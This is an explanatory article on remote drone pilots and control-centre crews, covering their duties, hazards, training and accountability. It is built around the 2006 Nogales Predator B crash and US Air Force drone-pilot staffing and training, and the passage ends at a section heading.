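# Remote drone pilots and control-centre staff: duties, training and accountability

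## What remote pilots and drone control centres do

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote pilot flies it, or supervises the software that flies it, from a place that may be a field fifty metres away or an air base on another continent. The pilot's consoles, displays and radio or satellite links make up the ground control station, which can be a handheld controller with a screen or a room full of desks. Drones range from insect-sized machines to the Global Hawk, a military jet weighing 6,700 kg. People use them to film, inspect pipelines, track wildfires, carry parcels, support police officers and fight wars.

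The term "unmanned aircraft" hides most of this work. Merlin, in *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, objected that many people control, operate and maintain such an aircraft from elsewhere, however autonomous it is. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a survey of the human side of the job, lists three features common to all drones: the pilot is apart from the aircraft, radio signals carry the commands, and the pilot works through a remote interface. Most of what is unusual about the work follows from these features.

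### Who does what

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed US Air Force drone with a 20-metre wingspan. Its pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the laser-aimed weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a mission coordinator joins them "when required"; the coordinator handles intelligence and messages between the crew and everyone else involved. Intelligence analysts called screeners watch the drone's video from another site and report what it shows, so a pilot may act on a typed description from someone they have never met.

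The pilot's and sensor operator's duties overlap more than their titles suggest. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the sensor operator also warns the pilot about other aircraft, terrain, worsening weather and departures from the cleared route, and watches every landing approach, ready to call it off. During take-off and landing, the two must look through different cameras. In quiet periods above 2,000 feet, the sensor operator's seat may be empty, leaving one pilot to run the aircraft alone.

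Traditionally, a separate launch-and-recovery crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. After take-off, it passes the aircraft to the mission crew, who fly it by satellite from the United States. The Air Force calls this "remote split operations", and it keeps most of the staff away from the war zone. Until recently, every Reaper landing needed a launch-and-recovery crew at the airfield, according to the 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*. Munguia, in *SLR*, describes how crews can now start the aircraft, taxi, take off and land from a distant site. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, an Air Force spokesperson said the automatic system still needs a human crew to ensure safety of flight.

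With a small camera drone, one person usually plans the flight, holds the controller, frames the picture and watches for bystanders and helicopters. Unlike the Reaper crew, that person can see the aircraft directly.

In a delivery fleet, software plans the routes and steers the drones, ground staff load parcels and look after the batteries, and remote pilots in an operations centre watch maps and status displays for trouble. The drones fly beyond visual line of sight, meaning that nobody on the team watches them directly. The number of drones one person can manage at once, an estimate called fan-out, therefore matters financially.

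### What distance takes away, and what it adds

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice building up on the windshield. A remote pilot works from displays, often with a narrow camera view. Merlin quotes one pilot as saying, "It was like I had lost four of my five senses." Hobbs mentions a drone that was flying upside down shortly before it crashed, apparently without its pilot knowing.

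Hobbs and Null, in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, asked 23 remote pilots to recall hazardous events and errors, and collected accounts of 90 incidents. One pilot did not notice that an aircraft had failed to level off until it was 300 feet past the correct altitude. Another described landings during which the sensor operator moved a camera, making the aircraft seem to turn when it was flying straight. These recollections come from a preliminary study and cover only events that the pilots could discuss in public, so they illustrate how things go wrong but are little help in estimating how often.

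Remote pilots also have to deal with a delay between giving a command and seeing its result. A command sent from a nearby antenna takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of processing at each end, and the returning image takes about as long. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, and a Reaper cruising at 200 knots covers roughly 100 metres in a second. Hobbs notes that even delays under 100 milliseconds can affect tasks that require continuous tracking. The delay also affects radio conversations, since the pilot's voice usually travels through the aircraft on its way to air traffic control. Pilots wait for a gap in the chatter before transmitting, but the gap has closed by the time their voice gets through.

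The pilot's displays and controls can also cause errors. On one NASA drone, the pilot needed seven steps through pull-down menus to make the aircraft stand out on the air traffic controller's radar, which takes one step in an ordinary cockpit. Hobbs and Null describe an incident in which someone put a manual down on a keyboard, pressing a series of keys that armed the command to deliberately end the flight. The crew noticed the countdown in time.

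Hobbs expects a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display to know more about nearby aircraft than a conventional pilot who relies on looking outside.

### Manual, supervisory and autonomous flight

An aircraft that needed constant steering would be hard to fly with a one-second delay and could not survive a break in the link, so nearly all drones have some automation. The remote pilot's job depends on which decisions the automation leaves to them.

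Under manual control, remote pilots decide every movement, such as how steeply to bank and how much power to add. Under supervisory control, they decide where the aircraft should go, how high it should fly and when to change the plan. The software works the controls while they watch, and they can decide to step in at any time. During autonomous flight they decide nothing, and the aircraft carries out choices people made earlier when writing the software and loading the route.

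These categories describe parts of a flight more than types of aircraft. A launch crew may take off by hand, the mission crew may then supervise an autopilot for hours, and if the link fails the flight is autonomous until it returns. Supervising can also be difficult. One of Hobbs's pilots ordered a holding pattern, and the aircraft turned the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and repeated the order, but it made the same wrong turn before the pilot managed to redirect it.

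### One flight, from planning to landing

Under the Reaper procedures, flight planning covers weather, fuel, objectives, communications, alternative airfields and an "emergency mission", the route that the aircraft will follow by itself if it loses its link. Other staff may do the planning, but the pilot in command is responsible for it, and nobody flies a mission without a briefing.

Before launch, the crew test the links and controls, and warn the ground crew before anything on the aircraft moves. The launch pilot tells the mission pilot about the aircraft's configuration and known faults. The mission pilot must know the state of both the aircraft and the control station before taking over. The handover is risky because the two stations have separate levers, which can be set differently. In one ground check, the first pilot had the engine idling and the parking brake on, but the receiving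 station was set to 80 per cent power with the brake off. When control switched, the aircraft jumped its chocks.

Some systems let both stations command the aircraft during a handover, so the pilots have to agree on who is sending commands. Others disconnect one station before connecting the next, which leaves several seconds or longer when no one can send a command. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has said it will not accept such a gap in future civil operations. Crews also change shifts during a flight. The Air Force has them swap one seat at a time, with a briefing for each swap, so that someone is always watching.

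The crew then monitor the flight, which is most of the job. At least once an hour they check fuel, oil, electrical power, engine, data link and the emergency mission. Hobbs describes control rooms where phones ring, people wander in, and colleagues rush to the console when something goes wrong, which can make it unclear who is in command. Monitoring is also monotonous, and more so when other people are kept out of the room.

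No radio link is perfectly reliable, so crews plan for losing it. Hobbs divides the event into stages:

1. The aircraft carries on with the last command while an onboard timer runs. Many breaks are very short, and turning for home at each of them would be disruptive.
2. When the timer runs out, the aircraft starts its preset procedure. It might climb to regain the signal, or, as Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, describes, fly to a preprogrammed area until the crew regain control.
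3. The link returns. The pilot makes sure that no control moved in the meantime will jolt the aircraft, and works out whether the old plan still holds.

Both the lost-link timer and the route can be set wrongly. One pilot, whose aircraft kept turning back and wasting fuel, set the timer to just short of the whole mission. This stopped the aircraft turning back, but a long wait is dangerous if the link drops while the pilot is briefly steering towards a mountain, because the aircraft will keep heading that way until the timer runs out. Another crew did not update their lost-link procedure during the flight, and for a time it would have sent the aircraft into terrain if the link had dropped. The next crew caught the mistake at the handover. A lost link usually cuts off the pilot's radio too, so the Air Force requires a working telephone in the control station for flights in controlled airspace.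 One crew in Hobbs's survey had a phone but no number for air traffic control.

The lost-link procedure is shorter for a small drone. Under the unsigned checklist in CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link*, the pilot announces the loss of link, tries the return-to-home function, checks the antenna and cables, and moves closer while keeping the drone in sight. If that fails, the pilot prepares for an uncontrolled landing.

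In other emergencies, the main difference from ordinary flying is that nobody is on board. The danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft, so deliberately crashing the drone in an empty place may be the right choice. Before wildfire flights in 2007, NASA chose more than 280 possible emergency landing sites. A command to end a flight is also a risk because it can be sent by mistake, and the first Global Hawk to be lost crashed after someone did this.

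On a normal return, the mission crew hand the aircraft back to the launch-and-recovery crew or land it automatically by satellite. During a manual landing, the crew must abandon the landing if the aircraft is descending steadily at more than 1,200 feet per minute below 200 feet, or more than 800 feet per minute below 50 feet. The sensor operator calls out the deviation, then checks that the pilot has set the controls to climb. Everyone debriefs afterwards.

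### Situation awareness and workload

Nearly all of these steps depend on someone noticing something in time. Researchers call this situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot can read the fuel gauge correctly but not realise that the tank is leaking, or know about the leak but misjudge how far the aircraft can still fly.

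Workload, the mental effort a task takes, stays low for hours on long drone missions and then jumps at landing or when something breaks. Pilots' attention drifts when they have little to do, and they miss things when they are overloaded.

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure situation awareness and workload. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten items after a task, each on a ten-point scale. Three items cover understanding, four cover the supply of attention, and three cover the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. The score is the sum of the understanding and attention ratings minus the sum of the demand ratings. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Its weighted version gives more weight to the scales that mattered most to each person.

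Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured situational awareness and workload in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen students and research staff watched a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles approached it, then reported how many there were and where they came from. With screens alone, the average item ratings for the drone were 4.30 for understanding, 5.09 for supply of attention and 5.76 for demand on attention, which gives an awareness score of (3 × 4.30) + (4 × 5.09) − (3 × 5.76) = 15.98. The car scored 21.28. Workload was higher for the drone, at 5.44 against 4.74. A vest that buzzed on the side of the approaching hazard raised the drone's awareness score to 21.52 without a significant change in workload.

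That is encouraging evidence for the vest, but the participants were not recruited as pilots and did not have to stay alert through a six-hour night shift. The trials were short, and a tone announced each hazard.

A more basic problem with SART is that people cannot lower their own ratings for a hazard they never noticed. The alternative is to freeze a simulation and quiz them on what is happening. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the freeze method captured what people knew, while SART tracked their confidence more closely. They also cite a study of control-room operators in which SART's demand and supply ratings grouped with NASA-TLX workload items, and only understanding formed a separate group. Since the two questionnaires measure the same thing to some extent, it is not very surprising that demand and workload rose together in all six of Wang and colleagues' own test conditions.

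### Who answers for what

In a Reaper crew, the pilot in command is responsible for safe flight, which means keeping the aircraft from hitting people, terrain or other aircraft. This pilot decides how many people may be in the station, whether it is safe to change crew, and whether to continue after equipment fails. The role can pass from one pilot to another during a mission. US civil rules also make a licensed individual responsible for safe flight, although a proposed rule would make a company responsible instead.

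Responsibility for how a drone is used is separate from responsibility for flying it, because a crew can fly correctly and still kill the wrong person or film someone they had no right to film. Air Force crews must positively identify a target before releasing a weapon and must follow the rules of engagement, but other people may have chosen the target, described it and cleared the strike. Some uses need approval from far above the crew. For example, under the Air Force procedures, the Secretary of Defense must approve flying a Reaper in support of civilian police in the United States.

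The operating organisation, meaning the company, agency or military body legally responsible for the operation, is accountable for training, equipment and staffing. Air Force commanders must issue local procedures, run training for automatic landings and keep crews free of other duties during a mission. This responsibility is easy to overlook after an accident, because the last mistake is usually a pilot's. One remote pilot in Hobbs's survey shut down the engine by mistake while hurrying to lower the landing gear. The station's designer had put the two switches next to each other, and an organisation had accepted that design and had crews use it.

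## The Predator B crash at Nogales in 2006

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone, which the US Air Force calls the Reaper, hit a desert hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which had hired the manufacturer, General Atomics, to fly and maintain it. The engine had stopped because the pilot switched consoles without first moving a lever.

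The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had never investigated a drone crash before this one. Its *Brief of Accident* (2007) sets out the facts, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a long letter to the border agency, explains why it wanted changes.

### From a frozen screen to the crash

The ground control station, at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever". For the pilot, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. For the camera operator, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

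If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. The second console's levers then took effect in whatever position they were already in, so the checklist required the pilot to match them to the first console's levers before switching. It also required pilots in both seats, but under the border agency's procedures, an avionics technician filled in as co-pilot.

Earlier that evening, the first console could not link to the aircraft before take-off. The manufacturer's support staff had not seen the fault before and recommended swapping the main processor cards of the two consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the drone left at 18:51, almost two hours late.

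The accident pilot flew from 19:00 to 21:00 and took over again at 03:00. Soon afterwards, the lower screen of his console went blank and came back with frozen data. The recorded times and the crew's accounts give this sequence:

1. The pilot told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the control station. At some point the pilot also phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.
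2. At 03:32:57 the pilot transferred control. He checked the ignition and the stabilisation system, but did not use the checklist or match the levers. He later said that he was in a "hurry". The second console's condition lever was in the middle position, so the transfer cut off the fuel.
3. At 03:33:01 an engine warning appeared on a lower display. The alarm tone was the same for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped. The second console's upper display was not showing engine data, which camera operators do not use.
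4. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, he said that the second console had locked up too. The technician switched off the ground antenna equipment to make the drone start its lost-link procedure. At 03:35:03 the station lost all data from the aircraft.
5. With no engine power, the drone could not make the climb that the procedure called for, and it glided down below the antenna's line of sight.
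6. The instructor arrived, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. He could not restore contact.

The loss of data came 126 seconds after the transfer. The second console worked throughout, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

The drone also had a backup satellite link and an automatic ignition system, which was one way to restart the engine. When the engine stopped, the drone ran on its battery and shut down the satellite equipment to save power. The automatic ignition could not work without that equipment.

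The drone also shut down its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer see its identity or altitude. They expected it to fly its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down out of its reserved airspace. Neither they nor the pilot declared an emergency.

### The pilot's hours and his approval

The pilot was 35 and had 3,571 flying hours, including 519 on the Predator A, an older drone with simpler engine controls. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, 5 of them in training. His experience met the border agency's requirements of 200 hours in crewed aircraft and 200 on drones of any type. But most of his drone hours were on the Predator A, which had no condition lever to match when changing consoles, so he could safely skip that step.

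The pilot had not completed five of the events on his training form, including handovers on the ground and in the air. The training records the NTSB received listed no specific training in switching consoles, and there was no Predator B simulator to practise on.

An Air Force representative normally checked a pilot's training records before the border agency decided whether to accept them. General Atomics didn't wait for that check to finish before asking the agency's own representative, who was still training for the role, to approve this pilot. The trainee agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station when the pilot flew. This was not the agency's standard practice. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative refused to approve the pilot because of the missing modules.

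### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the pilot's failure to use the checklist when switching consoles, together with the instructor's absence. It also listed as associated factors repeated, unresolved console lock-ups, inadequate maintenance procedures at General Atomics, and inadequate oversight by the border agency.

The statement omits the dual-purpose lever, although the NTSB criticised the lever in the letter and addressed accidental engine shutdowns in its first recommendation. A change proposed after the crash would block a transfer when the levers' positions did not match. The NTSB could not judge the change because the agency and General Atomics had not released the details.

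Other crews had already encountered the same hazard. In July 2004, the engine of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics drone that the Coast Guard was testing, stopped when control passed to another operator station with a fuel switch in the wrong position. The drone was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the FAA, described the incident 16 months before the Nogales crash. It also described a Predator that crashed after its crew did the handover steps in the wrong order, turning off both the engine and the stabilisation system.

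A log in the control station recorded 16 lock-ups since mid-December 2005. According to the NTSB, the agency and General Atomics had come to accept them as routine and restarted the system without finding the cause. The NTSB also objected to launching after the card swap, because the swap might only have moved a fault to the backup console.

The border agency was poorly placed to catch these problems. It had been ordered to start flying within a very short time and depended heavily on its contractor. It could not certify that the aircraft was airworthy, and the FAA had temporarily waived that requirement, partly for national security reasons. Because the FAA had little authority over such government flights, the agency had to regulate itself, but the staff who oversaw its maintenance lacked expertise in engineering and maintenance.

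The NTSB (2007) issued 22 recommendations with its findings, 17 of them to the border agency. Of those 17, five call for changes to the aircraft or consoles, five cover maintenance and parts, and two cover pilot training. The rest cover lost-link routes, coordination with air traffic control, recording of conversations, a backup pilot and a safety plan. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the other five, which are for the FAA, including one to require drone operators to report all safety-related malfunctions within 30 days.

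### The four levels of HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a method for sorting the causes of an accident by their distance from the final error. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of an organisation's defences has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Researchers at MIT applied it to Nogales. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, sorted the failures roughly as follows:

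| Level | What it covers | Failures at Nogales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the people doing the work | The pilot skipped the checklist; the camera operator left; the technician did not act as co-pilot |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Equipment and circumstances that make errors more likely or more harmful | The dual-purpose lever; frozen displays; automatic ignition that stopped working when the satellite equipment lost power; an outdated lost-link altitude |
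| Unsafe supervision | Failures by those directly overseeing the work | The instructor did not supervise the pilot, and the border agency did not make sure he was there |
| Organisational influences | Policies, resources and habits higher up | No simulator; tolerance of lock-ups; unclear authority over pilot approval; too little reliability analysis |

Every row below the first describes a latent failure, a weakness that existed before the pilot changed seats. Carrigan and colleagues argued that the NTSB had concentrated on the immediate errors and missed many organisational causes. They singled out complacency across several organisations and the lack of reliability analysis.

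They were only partly right, because the NTSB criticised both the tolerance of lock-ups and the agency's failure to require a full safety assessment from General Atomics in its letter. The MIT analysis did go further on how the pilot came to be flying. The NTSB recorded the missing simulator and the irregular approval but made no specific recommendation about either, while Carrigan and colleagues treated them as organisational failures. They also held the defence agency whose representative reviewed the pilots responsible, because its role overlapped confusingly with that of the border agency's trainee, and criticised General Atomics for seeking approval for a pilot it knew had not finished training.

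HFACS is better at finding causes than at judging how much each one mattered. Carrigan and colleagues cite the shortage of spare parts as evidence of poor maintenance oversight, but the NTSB found that the shortage played no part in this accident. They also infer a "culture of complacency" in General Atomics' training from one pilot's case, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Williams objected that an earlier HFACS study of Army drone accidents showed that decision-making mattered but did not identify the design faults in particular systems.

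The main proposed remedy is a console that cannot take control of the aircraft until its levers match those on the console handing over, which would protect the aircraft even if the pilot forgot to match them.

### Was the pilot a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for something over which they had limited control, which protects the technological system.

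Elish argues that automation has spread control among many people and machines, while responsibility has stayed with the operator. The US rule making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft has not changed for decades. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. "Human error" also usually refers to the operator's mistakes, although designers' mistakes are human errors too.

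Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off cooling pumps because of misleading information in the control room about the water. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The official reports described wider problems in both cases, but the news coverage focused on the operators.

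Elish accepts that the operator does not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, because investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In both of her main examples, the system had also behaved as its designers intended.

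Elish does not discuss Nogales, but part of Elish's argument fits the crash. An early FlightGlobal report opened by attributing the crash to operator error, citing preliminary information from the NTSB. In its coverage of the final findings, *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*, FlightGlobal still wrote that the pilot "mistakenly" shut down the engine. The lever worked as its designers intended, and the official statement of probable cause begins with the pilot and does not mention the lever.

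The rest of the investigation fits Elish's argument much less well. The NTSB blamed the instructor's absence, the maintenance and the agency's oversight, and most of its recommendations concern equipment or organisation, so it hardly protected the technology from blame. The pilot also had more control than the people in Elish's examples. Matching the levers would have kept the engine running, and he probably had time to read the short checklist at the console because the autopilot could hold height, speed and heading.

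The strongest evidence in the pilot's favour is how little preparation he had for that moment. General Atomics had built the consoles, trained and employed him, employed the instructor, and sought the approval. Reports that attributed the crash to "operator error" left out most of this.

### What a trained pilot still owes

This does not mean a pilot can blame the console for every mistake. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the nearest operator is often not the most culpable person, but that blame should depend on what the role could fairly demand. It is fair to expect a trained pilot to match the levers. Doing so takes a few seconds and no special judgement, and checklists exist because people forget things when hurried. The aircraft had survived its earlier lock-ups, although some happened on the ground and so did not test anyone's ability to switch consoles in flight.

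The duty was weaker for this pilot, but it still applied. His inexperience made the checklist more important, and if he knew that his approval depended on the instructor's presence, he could have refused to take over at 03:00. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of people and machines, allows that an operator in a crumple zone may be partly to blame even if they could not have caused the harm without the system around them. How much skill employers can assume is also unsettled. According to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), the competencies remote pilots need remain comparatively underexamined.

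Experiments on automated driving suggest that the public does not always blame the nearest person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a third study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a self-driving car's crash than for a human driver's. These findings are about cars, so they may not apply to a pilot who moved the controls himself.

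### How often people are part of the cause

Williams collected accident data from the safety centres of the US Army, Navy and Air Force. He first sorted the accidents by broad cause, allowing more than one per accident, and then sorted the human-factors cases by type, such as poor displays or procedural errors. He relied on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgement. The results varied widely between aircraft:

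| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | How it landed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | Automatic system |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | Pilot outside, watching the aircraft |
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | Pilot outside, watching the aircraft |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | Pilot using an onboard camera |

Williams's abstract gives the top figure as 68%, but 8 out of 12 is 67%. One accident more or less would change it by about eight percentage points. The Air Force data covered only the most serious accidents, while the Army and Navy lists included minor ones, which may partly explain the Predator's high share.

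Design explains some of the differences. Landing errors accounted for 68% of the Pioneer's human-factors accidents and 47% of the Hunter's. A pilot standing by the runway has to reverse left and right when the aircraft flies towards them. The Shadow's automatic landing system removed that problem but was involved in a quarter of Shadow accidents.

"Human factors" in these figures includes bad displays as well as pilot error. On the Predator, one sequence of function keys for the lights was almost the same as a sequence for cutting the engine. Turning off the autopilot meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds. A Shadow crew tried to shut down the engine of an aircraft that had already crashed, but its damaged antenna did not receive the command. The command was still waiting to be sent when the crew took control of a second Shadow, so it went to that aircraft and caused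 it to crash too.

Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, cite a later review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which unsafe acts made up 38% of the causal factors. This figure is hard to compare with Williams's because it is a share of causal factors, while Williams counted accidents.

In *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs quotes a figure from 2010 of 53 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the border agency's aircraft, against 7 for general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying. For 2015, he gives 4 Air Force Reapers lost per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.4 crewed aircraft. The Air Force figures count only lost aircraft, so they do not show that Air Force pilots were safer than the border agency's. All these rates are old and predate the wide use of automatic landing on the Reaper.

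### Pilots' own accounts

Crash counts also leave out the mistakes that crews catch in time. For the NASA study of 90 incidents, Hobbs and his colleagues met remote pilots in groups of two or three and used a technique from the 1940s, when researchers asked pilots about their own errors. Those earlier researchers found that many errors came from poor cockpit design, which led to standardised cockpits.

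The drone pilots described problems much like those at Nogales, including transfers between stations with different settings and controls shared between the aircraft and its payload. One pilot accidentally took control of an aircraft by pointing an antenna at it. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null report an even closer parallel in *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*. The crew of a 300-pound drone had reassigned its "parachute drop" button to the payload, then discovered during a proficiency check that pressing it also cut the engine to idle. The pilot restored power and recovered from the dive.

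Hobbs's team drew up 160 design guidelines for drone systems. One is to keep payload controls separate from those that affect the safety of the flight.

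## Training, staffing and strain in the US Air Force's drone crews

The pilot who crashed at Nogales had not finished his training on the Predator B. The Air Force, which flew the same aircraft in much larger numbers, had a school, a syllabus and simulators, but it was short of people. From 2007 until about 2022, commanders wanted more drone flights than Air Force crews could comfortably provide. It met much of that demand by working crews longer and training them less.

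Most of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and has reported on drone crews repeatedly since 2014.

### From borrowed pilots to a separate career

At first, every Air Force drone pilot came from crewed aircraft. The Air Force posted these officers to a drone squadron for one assignment, usually three or four years, and meant to send them back afterwards.

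Loaning pilots to drone units stopped working when demand grew. The Air Force measures its drone work in combat air patrols, each of which keeps one drone flying around the clock. According to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), the service flew one patrol in fiscal year 2001, 10 in 2006, 28 in 2008 and 50 in 2011. To staff them, it extended the loans and then made them indefinite, called up pilots from the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve, and delayed opening an advanced weapons school for drone crews. Some pilots were still flying drones after more than six years.

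In fiscal 2009, the Air Force began sending new graduates of pilot school straight to drones. The first nine took a four-week course with 100 hours of classes and computer simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First UFC Pilots Graduate*. This route was expensive because undergraduate training cost about $557,000 for each cockpit pilot, compared with about $65,000 for the corresponding stage of a drone-only course, officials told GAO.

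The Air Force set up that cheaper route in 2010 as a separate career field, coded 18X. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Solidifies RPA Pilot Training* reported that the first regular course would start in October (RPA, or "remotely piloted aircraft", is the Air Force's term for a drone). An early class had eight second lieutenants who had come directly from the Air Force Academy or university officer training, and one of their instructors told the magazine that they had "no bad habits to break".

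The new drone pilot career field had no senior officers, so in 2011 the Air Force permanently reclassified about 475 pilots of crewed aircraft, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, to lead and mentor the new drone pilots. By December 2013 it had 1,366 drone pilots. Only 18% of them had entered through the new career field, while 40% had transferred permanently from crewed aircraft and 42% were serving temporarily.

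In fiscal 2013 the Air Force recruited 110 new drone pilots against a goal of 179. Headquarters officials thought that potential recruits knew little about the job and that secrecy made it hard to advertise. Officials and pilots also described a stigma attached to flying from the ground.

Poor promotion prospects gave ambitious officers another reason to stay away. GAO examined 24 promotion boards held since 2006 and found that drone pilots did worse than the average officer in their category on 20 of them. On nine, they had the lowest promotion rate of any career field. GAO criticised the Air Force for not finding out why. Their promotion rates later improved, and GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) put the rates since 2013 at about the same level as other pilots'. Air Force officials credited the separate career field, which they said produced more competitive candidates. This is plausible,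 since many of the earlier pilots were on loan from other careers. In fiscal 2018, drone pilots still had only 83 of the staff jobs that help officers advance, compared with 330 for fighter pilots.

The Air Force continued for years to fill drone-pilot positions with cockpit pilots on temporary assignment. In March 2016, they held 37% of these positions, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), and headquarters staff said that no other Air Force career relied on temporary people to that extent. By December 2019, 1,127 of the 1,768 drone pilots, or 64%, had trained only for drones. Documents from 2024 show that the Air Force had stopped using temporary cockpit pilots.

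The US Air Force has mostly kept the job of flying drones for officers. Headquarters officials said this was because drones fly in complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles. The Army, however, lets enlisted soldiers fly its drones. The Air Force's exception is the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that enlisted airmen can also fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Enlisted Solo Flights in 60 Years* covered the first two master sergeants to fly solo at the start of their Global Hawk training.

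### What a new crew learns

A Reaper pilot or sensor operator needs about a year of training before flying combat missions. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) and GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) set out the stages, though the Air Force has since changed some of the teaching:

| Stage | Pilots | Sensor operators | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate courses | Flying a small crewed aircraft for 39 hours; instrument flying in a simulator; classes on drone fundamentals | Aircrew fundamentals; a basic sensor course | 5 months for pilots (2015) |
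| Formal training unit | Learning to fly the Reaper and carry out its main missions | Learning the Reaper's cameras and weapons guidance | 83 training days (2019) |
| Mission qualification | Learning the particular missions of their squadron | The same | Between 6 and 17 weeks, depending on the base (2019) |
| Continuation training | Keeping up and improving skills | The same | For as long as they fly |

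Pilots start training in Pueblo, Colorado, then move to Randolph Air Force Base in Texas. Sensor operators start at Lackland, also in Texas, before their own course at Randolph. Most active-duty crews then go to the formal training unit at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where pilots first fly a drone. After joining a squadron, qualified crew members still have to learn how that unit works.

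The Air Force also loses sensor-operator candidates before the first course. It screens recruits for behavioural and mental health problems during basic military training, and officials told GAO that about 11% of prospective sensor operators fail this screening.

The Air Force modelled the undergraduate stage on cockpit training but made it shorter, partly because mission crews did not learn to take off or land the Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave this reason when the first 18X pilots were moving on to the Reaper. Launch-and-recovery crews, trained separately at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, handled takeoffs and landings. The reason is weaker now that mission crews can do both by satellite.

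Borrowing from cockpit training also had a drawback. Students practised instrument flying in a simulator based on the T-6, a propeller-driven training aircraft. Hawkins reports in *RPA Training Next transforms pipeline to competency-based construct* that the officer running a reform of the course said the T-6 model left little flexibility for the Air Force's changing needs.

Before the reform, pilots and sensor operators spent only about four days training together in the undergraduate stage, so instructors at the next stage had to teach them how to work as a crew. The U.S. Air Force reported that under the reform they train together for four weeks in a T-6 simulator, with a simulated targeting camera added for the sensor operator to use. This is probably a bigger improvement than its length suggests, because the two members of a Reaper crew depend on each other to notice mistakes.

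Cockpit training is also changing, so older comparisons of cost and length may no longer hold. The 14th Flying Training Wing's *FUPT Graduation* (2025) reports that the first 24 pilots from a redesigned course graduated in May 2025.

Even the shortened drone course is longer than the training for small drones. US troops who fly drones of 20 pounds or less get about two weeks of training, and Ukraine's wartime courses are also much shorter than the Reaper course.

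### Too few crews

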